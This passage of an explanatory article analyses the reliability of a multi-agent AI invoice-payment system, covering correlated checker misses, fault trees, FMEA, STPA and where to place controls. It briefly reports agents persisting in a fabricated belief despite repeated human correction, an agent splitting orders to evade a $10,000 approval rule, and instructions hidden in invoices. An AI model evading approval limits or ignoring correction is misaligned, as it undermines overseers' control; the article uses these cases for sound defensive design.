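If 30 percent of the misses are common to both checkers, the probability that both miss a bad invoice is 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5 percent. That lets through 7 bad invoices a year instead of 2.

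The fault tree includes the shared miss as a separate basic event. If we leave out faults in intake, the memory and the payment tool, there are three minimal cut sets for paying a bad invoice: a shared miss, separate misses by A and B, or an objection that M overlooks. Merging agents do lose information, so the third needs its own estimate. If M overlooks 2 percent of the cases in which a checker objected, the chance of paying a bad invoice rises from 3.5 to 5.4 percent, or about 11 invoices a year.

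Under this model, adding a third copy of the checker would help little. With β at 0.3, it lowers the joint miss rate only from 3.5 to 3.0 percent, because most of the bad invoices that get past two copies would get past every copy. Three independent checkers would together miss only 0.1 percent of bad invoices.

### Measuring the shared fraction

To estimate β, the company can give both checkers the same set of known bad invoices, without letting either see the other's verdict. Suppose each misses 100 of 1,000 invoices, including 35 that both miss. Setting the formula equal to 0.035 gives a β of about 0.3. The 95 percent confidence range for the joint miss rate is 2.5 to 4.8 percent, so β could be between about 0.19 and 0.45. With only 100 test invoices, the company would expect three or four joint misses, too few for a useful estimate.

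In the 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the agents' models, training data and instructions, then measuring how similar their answers are and how often they disagree. They warn that agents can look more diverse than they are when they express the same idea in different words. Overall agreement is also a weak guide to β. Two independent checkers that each miss 10 percent of bad invoices would agree on 82 percent of them. With β at 0.3, agreement would rise only to 87 percent, but the number of bad invoices both miss would more than triple.

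Further tests can show where the shared misses come from. The company could give B different instructions, then a different model, then the original invoice instead of the intake agent's extract, and measure β each time. If β falls sharply only when B reads the original, the main common cause is the intake agent rather than the model. The company should also repeat the test with each checker able to see the other's answer if the real system will allow it. Reid and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who found substantial conformity in a range of leading models, so seeing a wrong answer could cause more joint misses.

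Replacing the model may not remove the shared misses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

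The 60 percent figure covers only cases in which both models have already failed, so it isn't an estimate of β. Two checkers that both approve a bad invoice have necessarily given the same wrong answer, and the company still has to measure how often both approve one. But the study is good evidence that different models share mistakes, so the company shouldn't assume β is zero just because its checkers come from different developers.

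A measured β also applies only to the mix of bad invoices in the test. Suppose 3 percent of them use a trick that neither checker recognizes. A fraudster who discovers the trick can use it on every invoice, and all of them will get through. Reid and colleagues give a similar example, in which five fraud-detection agents adapted from one model all miss the same new scheme and report high confidence because they agree.

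### False entries that return through the memory

If M approves an invoice with a fraudster's bank account, it also stores that account in the memory. The next time an invoice lists that account, the intake agent reports that the account matches the company's records, which makes both checkers more likely to approve the invoice.

Reid and colleagues describe a case of this kind from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file named after it, which other agents treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was none. The agents ran on different models, but this diversity was not enough to prevent the error. A single case can't show how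 often such errors occur, but this one shows that a stored error can survive correction.

The company can analyze the loop by unrolling it into one copy of the graph for each invoice, as with the loop in the attack graph. Suppose the system uses a false entry for an average of four later invoices before someone corrects it, and 15 percent of those uses lead M to store another false entry. The reproduction number, r, is then 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. The 1/(1 − r) formula from the study of blackouts gives an average of 2.5 false entries for each original one, including the original.

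To find out whether one false entry leads to others, the company needs to run long sequences of invoices in a test system, plant a false entry early and count the later ones. Testing invoices one at a time with an empty memory would never reveal this. The company needs many sequences because agents can act differently from the same starting point. Even if 300 independent sequences produced no further false entry, the company could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 percent of sequences would produce one.

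### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military introduced in the 1940s, the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail, what would follow from each failure, and how anyone would notice. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists typical failures for eleven layers of an AI system, from overheating processors to conflicts between agents. An analyst could use this list as a starting point.

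| Part | Failure | Effect | How someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reads 1.250,00 euros as 125,000 | Both checkers see the wrong amount | A checker compares it with the order |
| A | Misses a changed bank account | None if B objects | B's objection |
| M | Leaves out B's objection | The company pays a bad invoice | An audit compares M's orders with the checkers' verdicts |
| T | Repeats a payment after a lost confirmation | The company pays twice | The bank statement |
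| R | Returns another supplier's account | The checkers see a false match | The supplier reports a missing payment |

Many analysts rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. The resulting score can hide important differences. A failure rated 10, 2 and 3 scores 60, the same as one rated 3, 5 and 4, although the first could be a disaster and the second a nuisance.

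Tests can replace some of these ratings with measurements. In their factory example, Reid and colleagues propose planting the misread figure in a simulation and adding up the resulting costs. They also propose showing the faulty plans to a supply chain manager and timing how long the manager takes to trace the faults to the chart. The company could run the same tests with the intake agent and an invoice clerk.

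FMEA examines separate parts thoroughly, but it usually covers one failure at a time. In the table, a miss by A has no effect because B is assumed to be working. An analyst who stopped there would overlook the joint misses, which account for most of the bad payments in the fault tree.

### When nothing has failed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that methods like FMEA and fault trees are designed to find failures, whereas accidents can also arise from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as specified. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a normal, brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this as a sign of landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required.

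Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents. A retailer's forecasting agent predicts a surge in demand for old game consoles. One agent orders a large stock while another raises the price by 250 percent, so demand collapses as the consoles arrive. Each agent does its job, but neither accounts for the other's actions.

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such cases. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, with arrows for commands and for the feedback that controllers receive. Next, the analyst uses four standard categories to identify how each command could be unsafe, and works out what could lead to each unsafe command. For M's command to pay, the categories give these examples.

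| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | M holds back a valid invoice and the supplier stops deliveries |
| Given when it causes harm | M orders payment for something the company has already paid for |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | M orders payment before B has answered |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

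Suppose a supplier sends an invoice that lists the wrong address and, an hour later, a corrected one with a new number. The intake agent reads both correctly. The checkers compare each one with the purchase order, which stays open until the accounts update overnight, so they approve both. M finds no objections, and T pays twice, even though every part has followed its instructions. The checkers miss the duplicate because T sends them no information about the payments it has just made, as the drawing of commands and feedback shows.

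FMEA might miss this double payment because no part failed. STPA can identify it but doesn't give its probability, so it can't show whether the problem deserves more attention than the checkers' joint misses. The two analyses can be used together. Once STPA has identified the scenario, the company can count same-day corrections in past records. If there are 20 a year, they would cause 20 double payments, compared with 11 bad payments from missed problems and overlooked objections, so adding the missing feedback would be more urgent.

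Leveson is skeptical of assigning probabilities to design errors, because such an error is either present or absent and doesn't occur at random the way a worn-out pump fails. In this case, the company can avoid the difficulty by counting the situations that expose the error. It can't do that for a situation that has never occurred, so some of the scenarios that STPA finds will have no reliable probability.

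### Where to place the controls

Each control changes some arrows in the graph and adds others. The simplest control here is to send T's payment records to both checkers immediately, which would prevent the double payments. But a false or delayed record would then mislead both checkers, so this control creates another common cause.

To make the checks more independent, the company could build B on another developer's model and let it read the original invoices. If this lowered β from 0.3 to 0.1, the joint miss rate would fall from 3.5 to 1.8 percent. A less accurate checker could also be worth using. If B missed a third of bad invoices but its misses were fully independent of A's, the joint rate would be 3.3 percent, slightly below the 3.5 percent for two copies of the better checker.

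The new checker requires another supplier and another round of tests. Payments also stop if either developer's service fails, and instructions hidden in an invoice can now reach B directly. A second checker of any model also adds false alarms. If each checker independently and wrongly flags 5 percent of valid invoices, the two together will hold back about 950 valid invoices a year instead of 490.

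Extra checks also use computing power and energy. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest reducing them when the risk is low. The company might use only one checker for small invoices from familiar suppliers. But if the memory determines which suppliers count as familiar, this adds an arrow from R to the decision to run the second check, and a false entry in the memory could switch that check off.

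Limits on actions belong at the payment tool because every route to a loss passes through it. T could refuse large payments, or payments to a recently changed account, until a person approves them. This limits the loss from a mistake, though it doesn't make the agents more accurate. The limit should apply to the total paid to each supplier over a month, so that agents can't avoid it by splitting payments. In another example from Reid and colleagues, one agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, and another avoids the rule by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999.

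If the limits sent 5 percent of invoices to a person, they would send about two per working day. At a company with a million invoices a year, they would send 200 a day, and reviewers might begin to approve them without checking them properly. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and mixing in known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The reviewer also becomes a new part of the graph. If M writes the summary that the reviewer reads, the reviewer won't see an objection that M has overlooked.

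A stop on the return route would keep M from writing directly to the memory. The system could hold each new bank account in a queue until someone confirmed it using a phone number from an earlier contract. If this halved the number of times the system used a false entry, r would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the average number of false entries from 2.5 to 1.4. The check would take staff time and delay payments to suppliers that have really changed banks. It would also add an arrow from the phone records to the memory, so a false phone number could lead someone to confirm a false account.

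The company could also add an automatic stop that halts all payments after an unusual number of new accounts. This adds an arrow from the alarm to every payment, so a false alarm could delay thousands of valid ones. Saved copies of the memory would let staff remove false entries afterwards, but they wouldn't bring back money that had already left, because Reid and colleagues note that an organization can't unilaterally reverse a completed transaction with another.

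Separated memory would give each supplier its own store, so a false entry for one supplier couldn't affect another. The feedback loop would still exist within each store. Separation would also make it harder to notice one bank account listed under five supplier names, a common sign of fraud. The system would need an index to find the right store for each invoice, and an error in the index could affect every supplier.

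The company could instead store details that staff have verified separately from those that agents have written. The checkers could then give less weight to unverified entries, and staff could still compare accounts across suppliers. Someone has to keep the verified store up to date. Only a few people should be able to change it, because the checkers will rely on it more than on any other source.
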